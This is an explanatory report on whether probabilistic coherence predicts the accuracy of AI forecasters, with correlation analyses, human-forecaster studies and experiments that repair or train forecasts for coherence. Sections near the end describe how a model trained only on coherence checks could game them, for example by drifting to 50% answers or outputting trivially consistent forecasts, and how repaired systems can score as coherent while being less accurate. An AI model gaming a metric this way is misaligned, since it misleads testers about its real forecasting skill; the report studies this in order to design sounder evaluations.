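A correlation r between coherence and accuracy scores is easier to interpret as the chance that the more coherent of two forecasters is also the more accurate. If the two scores follow a joint normal distribution, this chance is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. The last row below instead uses the correlation that Paleka and colleagues calculated between a model's Brier score and its error rate on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects.

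| Basis for choosing | Correlation, platform | Chance of choosing correctly | Correlation, news | Chance of choosing correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product rule, two events (arbitrage) | 0.92 | 87% | 0.71 | 75% |
| All ten checks (arbitrage) | 0.62 | 71% | 0.49 | 66% |
| Negation (arbitrage) | 0.60 | 70% | −0.36 | 38% |
| MMLU error rate | 0.55 | 69% | 0.38 | 62% |

### How much 14 forecasters can establish

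These correlations are uncertain because there were so few forecasters. The usual method for getting a confidence interval converts r to z = ½ log((1 + r) / (1 − r)), which is 0.725 for a correlation of 0.62. With n forecasters, z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), or 0.30 if n is 14. The 95% interval for z is therefore 0.13 to 1.32, which converts back to correlations of 0.13 to 0.87. The chance that the more coherent of two forecasters is also the more accurate could therefore be from 54% to 84%. For the combined score on news questions, the interval for the correlation is −0.05 to 0.81, which includes zero.

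Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the forecasters as independent. GPT-4o has most of the same strengths and weaknesses whether it answers directly or reasons first, and the three Llama models are closely related. If the 14 forecasters provided only as much information as nine independent ones, the interval for 0.62 would widen to between −0.07 and 0.91. The interval for the product rule's 0.92 would be 0.66 to 0.98, still above zero.

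The product rule's result has a different weakness, because its correlation was the highest of ten checks' correlations. With 14 independent forecasters, a single correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to be statistically significant, but the highest of ten has to exceed about 0.70. By the arbitrage metric, only the two product rules pass this stricter test, and they pass it on both sets of questions. By the frequentist metric, the bounds on "and" pass on both sets, while the product rules fall just short on news questions. The news results also partly replicate the platform results, though with the same forecasters. A tester who picked the two-event product rule for its correlation of 0.92 on platform questions would have found 0.71 on news questions.

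Some features of the Brier score may have lowered the correlations. A strong model can score worse than a weak one if its training ended earlier. The score also gives little weight to rare events. In an example from Paleka, Goel and colleagues, half of the questions are about events that happen 50% of the time and half about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster that always answers with these frequencies has an expected score of 0.149. If it also predicted every rare event perfectly, its expected score would improve only to 0.125. A coherence check that detected skill with rare events might therefore correlate only weakly with the Brier score.

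### Why some checks do better

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks. It fails the two product rules and the identity F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(not-P and Q). On news questions, the three checks it fails had the highest correlations by the arbitrage metric, averaging 0.70, while the other seven averaged 0.03. On platform questions, the averages were 0.63 for the three and 0.41 for the other seven.

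A possible explanation is that hedging towards 50% makes forecasters less accurate, and only some checks detect it. Suppose the correct forecasts are 0.2 for P, 0.5 for Q given P, and 0.1 for both. A forecaster that moves each of them a fifth of the way to 50% gives 0.26, 0.5 and 0.18. These forecasts violate the product rule, since 0.26 × 0.5 is 0.13, not 0.18, but the forecaster's probabilities for P and not-P still add up to 1. This explanation is a conjecture that fits results already known, and it doesn't account for the bounds on "and", which had fairly high correlations even though hedging never violates them.

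The product rules might instead measure how well a model reads complicated questions. A weak model could miss both the condition in "given that the United States passes its law" and details that matter for accuracy. But the law of total probability also uses conditional questions, and its arbitrage correlations were only 0.20 and −0.11.

The negative correlation for negation could easily be due to chance, since its interval runs from −0.75 to 0.21. If it is real, the choice of questions may explain it. The researchers made most of their news questions by changing details of real events, so many of them probably resolved to no. If an event has a 10% chance of happening, a forecaster that leans towards low numbers might give it 0.20 and its negation 0.60. This forecaster fails the negation check, but its expected Brier score on the original question is 0.10. Another forecaster that gives 0.45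 and 0.55 is coherent but has a worse expected score of 0.21.

The choice of check can reverse the ranking of two models. On news questions, GPT-4o-mini averaged an arbitrage score of 0.036 on the negation check, and o1-mini averaged 0.08. On the three-event product rule, GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.084 and o1-mini 0.04.

Paraphrase checks may also be poor predictors of accuracy outside forecasting. Paleka and colleagues cite a study by Raj and colleagues that found little or no correlation between consistency across paraphrases and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

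### A higher correlation on stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar ranked their 15 models by Dutch-book profit and by Brier score, and the rankings had a correlation of 0.91. The 95% interval is roughly 0.75 to 0.97 if the models are independent, but ten of the 15 came from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Both scores used the same forecasts, which can by itself create a correlation between them. Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, warn that noisy answers are both less coherent and less accurate. Random errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points add 0.01 to a model's expected Brier score, about half the difference between the best and worst of the 15 models. Two models with equally good information could therefore differ on both scores because one is noisier. A stricter test would measure coherence on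 some questions and accuracy on others.

Leakage could also have raised the correlation. Several of the models were trained on data from after the forecast dates, and a model that had memorised the returns would be both accurate and coherent. The models can't have memorised much, because their Brier scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, and a forecaster that gave each event its long-run frequency would score about 0.205 if returns followed a bell curve. But the scores are so close together that a little memorisation would be enough to change the ranking. By the leakage formula given earlier, a leak with a strength of just over 1% would improve a score of 0.205 to 0.200. Leakage can't explain the position of GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, because OpenAI released it before the first forecast date.

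A more basic reason for caution is that next-day stock returns are almost unpredictable, so accuracy on these questions consists mostly of giving each event a probability that matches its frequency. A model can estimate those frequencies by counting the 60 past returns in the prompt. Correct counts automatically give coherent probabilities, so a model that counts well does well on both coherence and accuracy. A model has nothing similar to count when the question is whether Canada will adopt an AI policy, so the 0.91 may not carry over to politics.

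Coherence separated 101 of the 105 pairs of models and the Brier score only 32, so in at least 69 pairs one model was detectably more coherent but neither was detectably more accurate. A tester would most like to use coherence as a tiebreaker in these pairs, but the data can't show whether it would pick the better model. FutureSearch's correlation of 0.85 doesn't settle this either, because its score depends on a reviewing model's judgments instead of the rules of probability.

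### General ability as a common cause

A more capable model may be better at both logic and forecasting, in which case the two scores would be correlated even if coherence contributed nothing to accuracy. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that this explains part of their result, and they included MMLU for comparison. The combined arbitrage score predicted accuracy slightly better than MMLU did on both sets of questions, but 14 forecasters are far too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.62 from one of 0.55. The two-event product rule beat MMLU by a much wider margin.

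To find out what coherence adds, we need to know how strongly it correlates with MMLU, which the paper doesn't report. Suppose the correlation is 0.7. The correlation between coherence and the Brier score that remains after accounting for MMLU is then

(0.62 − 0.7 × 0.55) / √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.55²)) = 0.39

for the combined score on platform questions, with an interval of −0.20 to 0.78. For the two-event product rule, the same calculation gives 0.90 on platform questions and 0.67 on news questions, and neither interval includes zero. On this assumption, the product rule would add something to MMLU, while the combined score might not.

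However, MMLU is a crude measure of the relevant ability. It tests knowledge of exam subjects, and the researchers had to use approximate scores for some forecasters. A short accuracy test would be a better comparison. If a model's Brier score on 100 resolved questions predicted its accuracy on other questions as well as coherence did, the coherence test would be worthwhile only when no resolved questions are available.

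Among human forecasters, intelligence could explain a correlation between coherence and accuracy. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy in two seasons of a geopolitical forecasting tournament, and intelligent people may well be more coherent too.

If coherence and accuracy both result from a forecaster's ability, a coherence score can still help someone choose a forecaster, provided that no measure that is easier to obtain predicts accuracy as well. The common cause matters more to a developer who hopes to improve accuracy by making forecasts more coherent, because greater coherence may not improve the underlying ability.

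### Coherence and accuracy in people

Early studies of people found no consistent relationship between coherence and accuracy. In one, professional economists estimated probabilities about prostate cancer and medical tests, and the correlation was close to zero. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues argue that some of the early experiments were too small. They also point out a flaw in the scoring. The accuracy score counted errors in both directions, but the coherence score let totals that were too high cancel totals that were too low.

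Zhu and colleagues avoided both problems. They asked 45 poker novices, 37 amateurs and 186 experts how often certain three-card combinations would appear in 1,000 deals, and also posed the same problems as draws of coloured balls from an urn. Each group of three questions covered every possible outcome, so the answers should have added up to 1,000. The researchers always measured coherence on one group of questions and accuracy on another, which gave them 30 correlations for each type of player. Of these 30, 25 were significantly positive for novices, 16 for amateurs and 27 for experts, and none was significantly negative for any type of player.

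The correlations barely changed after accounting for recent poker experience or knowledge of gambling fallacies. Zhu and colleagues suggest another common cause, the number of cases a person imagines before answering. Imagining more cases reduces noise, which improves both coherence and accuracy. Averaging a language model's forecasts over ten runs should help in the same way.

Other researchers have used coherence to decide how much weight each person's forecasts get when they are pooled with other people's. Collins and colleagues report that this improved pooled forecasts of sports, the economy and US presidential elections, the last in work by Wang and colleagues in 2011. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), Karvetski and colleagues improved on a simple average by up to 30%.

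In the general-knowledge part of that work, 58 students judged statements on 60 topics, such as whether Neil Armstrong was the first man on the Moon, whether Buzz Aldrin was, and whether one or the other was. Suppose Ana gives these statements 0.95, 0.05 and 1, which is coherent, and Ben gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. Ben's nearest coherent answers are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7, at a distance of √(3 × 0.1²) = 0.17. One method gives each person the weight

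weight = e^(−β × distance)

where a larger β penalises incoherence more. With β = 10, Ana's weight is 1 and Ben's is 0.18. The weighted average of their coherent answers puts the probability that Armstrong was first at 0.87, compared with 0.68 if they count equally.

Collins and colleagues reanalysed these data using the average absolute error and found that weighting reduced it by up to 21%. They offer two reasons why weighting can work. Some tasks require people to apply the rules of probability. In a set of problems about invented turtle species, which people could solve with Bayes' rule, weighting reduced the error by up to 38%. In other tasks, coherence is a sign of knowledge. Someone who knows that Armstrong was first will answer all three questions coherently without thinking about probability. Collins and colleagues expect both reasons to apply to forecasting.

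Weighting forecasts by coherence worked better when other topics separated the related questions than when they came one after another. People who see related questions together can make their answers add up even if they know nothing about the subject, so coherence should be a weaker sign of knowledge in that case. This supports asking a language model each question in a separate session when the aim is to predict its accuracy.

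The human data also support the conjecture about answers of 50%. Karvetski and colleagues got better results when they left the negation rule out of the coherence score, because people who had no idea gave 0.5 to a statement and 0.5 to its opposite. On the turtle problems, four people answered 0.5 to everything, which made them perfectly coherent. In large groups, the strictest weighting sometimes made the pooled answer worse by relying on them.

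### Which forecasts to trust

A user who already has a forecaster may want to know which of its forecasts are reliable. The best evidence on this also comes from studies of people. Collins and colleagues found that weights based on a person's coherence on the topic in question were much more useful than weights based on the same person's coherence on the other 59 topics. Weights from the other topics brought small gains when related questions were far apart and almost none when they were together. On the turtle problems, where every answer needed the same skill, coherence on one kind of problem was a better guide to accuracy on another.

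Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025), in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, developed a stand-alone questionnaire for measuring people's coherence. A general test like this may identify people who reason well about probability, but Collins and colleagues' results suggest that it will be less useful for finding those who know the most about a particular subject. For the same reason, a language model's coherence on stock returns may be a poor guide to its accuracy on elections.

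The question is still open for language models. Paleka and colleagues' method of building tuples around a single forecasting question could give each question its own coherence score, but they report no results from doing this. Andrews and Sarkar correlate only the averages for whole models.

Correlating coherence violations with Brier scores across one model's questions would be misleading. Even a perfect forecaster gets worse Brier scores on events with probabilities near 50% than on rare ones. Random errors, and the violations they cause, also tend to be larger near 50%. The two scores would therefore be correlated even if coherence didn't indicate which forecasts were good. A tester could avoid this by comparing only questions with similar forecasts, such as those between 40% and 60%. They could also subtract the Brier score of a common benchmark, such as a market price on the same date,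 and check whether the model does worse relative to the benchmark on questions where it is less coherent.

The test would need many questions, since one outcome is little evidence of whether a 60% forecast was good. It would also need to cover several subjects, to distinguish a model that is generally unreliable on one subject from a model whose individual coherence violations indicate which of its forecasts are bad.

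### Using the score to screen or rank forecasters

The evidence is strong enough to use coherence scores for screening. A forecaster that regularly gives 60% to both an event and its opposite is guaranteed to lose 0.01 in Brier score per question, which is large compared with the differences between good forecasters. A tester can reject it without relying on any correlation between coherence and accuracy. Passing the screen is not evidence of accuracy, because a forecaster that hedges, or is confident but ignorant, can still be coherent. A tester should not reject a forecaster for violations that barely worsen its Brier score, such as GPT-OSS-120B's on stock returns.

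Ranking is harder to justify. It makes most sense when the forecasters differ widely and their questions won't resolve for years, because the alternative is then a general benchmark or a guess. The tester should use questions on the subject that matters, ask them in separate sessions, and include the product rules instead of relying on negation alone. The tester should also check the ranking against short-term questions on the same subject, using different questions for coherence and accuracy. With 30 unrelated forecasters, a correlation of 0.62 would have an interval of 0.33 to 0.80, which is still wide but clearly above zero. Paleka and colleagues hypothesise that the relationship also holds for longer horizons and more capable forecasters, but nobody can confirm this for ten-year questions until they resolve.

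A tester should not use coherence to choose between forecasters of similar accuracy, or to estimate a forecaster's eventual Brier score. The correlations also come from forecasters that nobody had adjusted to pass coherence checks, so they may not hold for one that has been adjusted.

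## Whether making forecasts more coherent makes them more accurate

An experiment can show whether making a forecaster more coherent would also make it more accurate, which a correlation can't. The researcher repairs one forecaster's forecasts (changes them after the fact so that they violate fewer rules) and compares the Brier scores before and after.

### ArbitrageForecaster

Paleka and colleagues ran this experiment in 2024 with a system they call ArbitrageForecaster, which repairs the answers of another forecaster. For each question, it follows four steps:

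1. Write related questions that form a tuple with the original question.
2. Ask the base forecaster each question separately.
3. Find the coherent prices to which a trader would move the market to guarantee the largest profit.
4. Return the new price for the original question and discard the others.

In the earlier paraphrase example, ArbitrageForecaster would average the two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.4, in log-odds and answer 0.555. For a negation pair, it averages the forecast for P with the one implied by the forecast for not-P.

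One round of repair doesn't guarantee coherent answers, because the system builds a different tuple for each question. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The system repairs the first forecast against the second, which gives about 0.55, and the second against the third, which gives about 0.65. The two repaired forecasts are still about 0.1 apart. A second round repairs them in the same way and brings the first to about 0.6. Paleka and colleagues expected repeated rounds to work best on negation, because the negation of a negation is nearly the original question again.

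They tested up to four rounds of repair with GPT-4o-mini as the base forecaster. The table gives its average arbitrage scores on news questions without repair and after four rounds of each kind of repair. Lower scores are better.

| Rule used for the repair | Negation | Paraphrase | Product rule, two events | All ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
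| Negation | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Law of total probability | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

The negation repair almost eliminated negation violations, but it more than doubled the product-rule violation and made the forecasts less accurate. Nearly all the loss in accuracy came in the first round, which raised the Brier score to 0.204. The paraphrase repair and the repair based on the law of total probability both improved accuracy. The total-probability repair lowered the Brier score to 0.171 after two rounds and reduced the average violation on all ten checks.

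Paleka and colleagues conclude that repair makes a forecaster more coherent on the rule it uses, but doesn't reliably improve its coherence on other rules or its accuracy. They had expected repair with the law of total probability to do better, because it makes the forecast for P take account of a second event Q, with a new Q in every round, but they consider the evidence for that idea unclear. To test it, they suggest comparing the repaired forecaster with one that only reasons about the same related questions before it answers.

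The results also lack a comparison with averaging repeated forecasts of the same question. Four rounds of repair using the law of total probability use twelve extra forecasts per question, and averaging extra forecasts improves accuracy by itself. The best repair improved the Brier score by 7.6%. In a later experiment with GPT-5.1, averaging ten runs improved it by 6.6%. The models and questions were different, but the similar gains suggest that noise reduction could explain much of the better repairs' improvement.

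Cost limited what the researchers could try. Using all ten checks takes 49 model calls per question, and each further round multiplies that number by 49. With GPT-4o-mini, they estimated the cost per question at about 2 cents for one round and about $2,500 for four.

### Why a guaranteed gain can miss the question that matters

A repair can make a forecaster less accurate even though, for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set scores better whatever happens. That guarantee covers the total score of all the questions in the tuple, and ArbitrageForecaster returns a forecast for only one of them.

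Suppose a forecaster gives 0.20 to an event and 0.60 to its negation. The second forecast implies 0.40 for the event, so the repair moves the two forecasts to 0.29 and 0.71. The table shows the change in the logarithmic score, for which higher is better:

| Outcome | Question about the event | Question about its negation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | +0.371 | −0.322 | +0.049 |
| Event doesn't happen | −0.119 | +0.168 | +0.049 |

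The pair's total score improves by 0.049, its arbitrage score, whether or not the event happens. But if the event doesn't happen, the repair makes the forecast for the original question worse. If only 10% of such events happen, 0.20 was a better forecast than 0.29.

There is an exact condition for when the repair helps. Let a be the forecast for the original question, b the forecast implied by the other question in the pair, p the repaired forecast, and V the arbitrage score. For any negation or paraphrase pair, whatever the outcome,

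score of p = (score of a + score of b) / 2 + V / 2

The repaired forecast therefore always scores better than the average score of the two forecasts it replaces. Over many questions, it beats a on average only if b scores worse than a by less than V. For GPT-4o-mini's negation pairs, V averaged 0.036, so the repair would have reduced accuracy if the forecasts implied by the negated questions scored worse than the direct ones by more than that.

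Two wordings of one question should be about equally easy to answer, which may be why the paraphrase repair helped. Negated questions are probably harder. In the tests of GPT-5.1 by Yuan and colleagues, the Brier score was 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their negations, although the outcome of one determines the outcome of the other. The average squared gap between the direct and the implied forecast was 0.047. A forecast halfway between two others has a squared error equal to their average error minus a quarter of the squared gap, so meeting in the middle would have given

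(0.152 + 0.176) / 2 − 0.047 / 4 ≈ 0.152

Enforcing the negation rule this way would have removed every negation violation and left GPT-5.1's accuracy where it was.

Poor answers to negated questions could also explain the rise in product-rule violations. Suppose GPT-4o-mini gave a probability of 0.10 that two events would both happen, and 0.60 that "it is not the case that both will happen". The repair would raise the 0.10 to 0.21. If the forecasts for the separate events changed less, the product rule would fail. The share of tuples that violated the bounds on "and" rose from 20% to 65% over the four rounds, which fits this explanation.

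A smaller mismatch is that ArbitrageForecaster's guarantee applies to the logarithmic score, while the researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score. In the example, ArbitrageForecaster's adjustment slightly raises the pair's total squared error if the event happens, from 1.000 to 1.008. Moving the forecasts to 0.30 and 0.70 instead would reduce the error whether or not the event happens.

### Reconciling forecasts with their reasoning

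When two forecasts conflict, it's impossible to determine from the numbers alone which one is wrong. Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with a forecaster that gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. The smallest correction changes both forecasts to 0.45. If the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, both forecasts improve. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, the first forecast was already exactly right, and the correction makes it less accurate.

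The reasoning behind the forecasts may help settle the conflict. One forecast might rest on the candidate's standing within the party, and the other on polls and the state of the economy. Someone who reads both can weigh the evidence together and may reach a third forecast.

Yuan and colleagues trained a language model to revise related forecasts together. First, GPT-5.1 with web search answered each base question and its related questions separately, with a short explanation for each answer. They then gave the whole cluster of questions, forecasts and explanations to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a relatively small open-weight model, which revised every forecast. Training rewarded this model about equally for accuracy on the base questions, obeying the rules of probability, and staying close to the original forecasts.

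The researchers divided the questions by date so that nothing from the test period could enter the training data. The training questions were published between March 2025 and mid-February 2026 and had resolved by the end of February. They used questions from March and April to choose the best version of the model, then tested it on questions published between 10 May and 5 July, after Qwen's release.

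The revised forecasts had a Brier score of 0.138, a 9.3% improvement from 0.152. Violations fell by 89% for negation pairs, 90% for partitions and 83% for nested events. The Brier score on the negated questions improved by 20%, to 0.141, which brought it close to the score on the original questions.

Comparing several alternatives helps identify what produced the gain. Negative numbers in the table are improvements on the unrepaired forecasts, and the middle column covers negation pairs and partitions together.

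| Method | Brier score | Negation and partition violations | Nested-event violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model, full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Trained model, no reward for coherence | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Trained model, ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1, shown the explanations | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |
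| Projection (smallest correction that obeys the rules) | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Trained model, not shown the explanations | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1, given the rules but no explanations | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Four of these methods removed roughly 80% or more of the violations. Their effects on accuracy ranged from a 9.3% improvement to a 4.0% decline, so the gain in coherence can't have determined the change in accuracy.

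The explanations made a much larger difference. Without them, the trained model improved accuracy no more than projection did, even though it had learned from the same outcomes and removed most of the violations. The difference between the versions with and without explanations is far too large to be chance. Untrained GPT-5.1 also did better with the explanations, although the version without them also had to satisfy every rule exactly.

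Part of the benefit may come from having more research to read. GPT-5.1 searched the web separately for each question, so a cluster of seven questions gave the trained model up to seven reports on one subject. The version that read ten reports on a single question did about as well. Even the full method's advantage over a plain average of ten runs could be due to chance.

The closest thing to a direct test is a comparison between the full method and a version trained without the coherence reward. The two were equally accurate, but the version without the reward had several times as many coherence violations. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers also doubled the weight on accuracy when they removed the reward. Still, the result suggests that a developer can add a coherence reward without losing accuracy, but shouldn't expect to gain any.

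Making forecasts more coherent can still be worthwhile for users who need probabilities that don't contradict each other. The method is harder to apply to large groups of questions, because the model must read every explanation in the group at once. Someone must also specify how the questions are related, and the method handles only negation, partitions and nesting.

### Training on outcomes alone

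*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* describes the reverse experiment, improving the accuracy of a model, Qwen3-8B, and observing what happens to its coherence. The researchers generated about 50,000 questions from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date, and added 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The model gave an answer and a probability that the answer was right. Training rewarded correct answers and well-judged probabilities on each question separately, without comparing answers across related questions.

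The trained model was more accurate on later news questions and more coherent on the 2028 test set of Paleka and colleagues. The paper's main text reports improvements of 44% on the arbitrage metric and 19% on the frequentist metric, but the overall scores given earlier fell by less, 15% and 4%. Both pairs of figures could be correct if the larger ones are averages of the percentage changes on each check, because a large percentage fall in a small score would then count as much as the same percentage fall in a large score.

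In theory, we should expect some improvement in coherence, because a forecaster minimises its expected Brier score by giving every event its true probability, and true probabilities are coherent. A model that moves towards them should therefore generally contradict itself less, though not necessarily at every step. The version that Yuan and colleagues trained without a coherence reward fits this pattern, with about half as many violations as the original forecasts. This is weaker evidence, because that model could see the related questions side by side.

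The evidence that improving accuracy makes forecasts more coherent is thus better than the evidence that improving coherence makes them more accurate. But it comes from few models, and nobody can yet score most of the 2028 forecasts. The training may also have made the model's answers less noisy, which would improve both measures without improving its understanding of how events are related.

### Training for coherence directly

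Coherence is an attractive training target because measuring it doesn't require outcomes. A developer could generate unlimited questions about 2040 and penalise the model today for every violation. Andrews proposes using the Dutch-book profit as the penalty. Andrews and Sarkar add that this profit scores a whole set of answers exactly, so it may be a less noisy training signal than another model's judgment. They hope that training on sets of related events would lead a model to consider those events even when a user asks about only one. GPT-OSS-120B was almost perfectly coherent when it saw all 14 stock questions together, so it may already have the necessary ability.

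Andrews also stresses that coherence doesn't make a model's beliefs sensible, and so recommends the penalty only alongside other training signals. For example, always answering 50% passes some coherence checks, and a model trained only on those checks could drift towards that answer.

Paleka and colleagues suggest two defences. The developer could pick checks at random for each question, because a model would struggle to satisfy many different rules without a consistent picture of the world. Or a second model could search for the checks the forecaster is most likely to fail. Both would make the target harder to game, but a forecaster that predicts every stock will rise by exactly 150% would still pass.

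### Testing a forecaster that someone has repaired

Repairing forecasts can produce a good coherence score without the knowledge or careful reasoning that such a score might otherwise indicate. Of the eight methods in the table for GPT-5.1, the least accurate is tied for most coherent. A tester who used those three checks to choose between repaired systems could easily pick a forecaster worse than the original.

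Checks that the repair didn't use remain more informative. ArbitrageForecaster's negation repair makes GPT-4o-mini look nine times as coherent on negation, but the product-rule check still shows the problem. The average over all ten checks ranked the five versions of GPT-4o-mini in almost the same order as their Brier scores, swapping only two versions whose Brier scores differed by 0.001. Five versions of one model are little evidence, but the result supports using a wide range of checks and keeping some secret from the developer.

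A tester should find out whether a system adjusts its forecasts to make them more coherent before returning them and, if so, ask for the original forecasts too. The originals are the better guide to the underlying model's accuracy, while the adjusted forecasts show how often users will receive contradictory numbers.

A tester can use resolved questions to check a developer's claim that a repair improves accuracy. The Brier score should cover only the questions that users would ask, leaving out the negations and other questions written for the repair. The comparison should also include a plain average of as many forecasts as the repair uses, since averaging alone improved GPT-5.1's forecasts more than twice as much as projection did.
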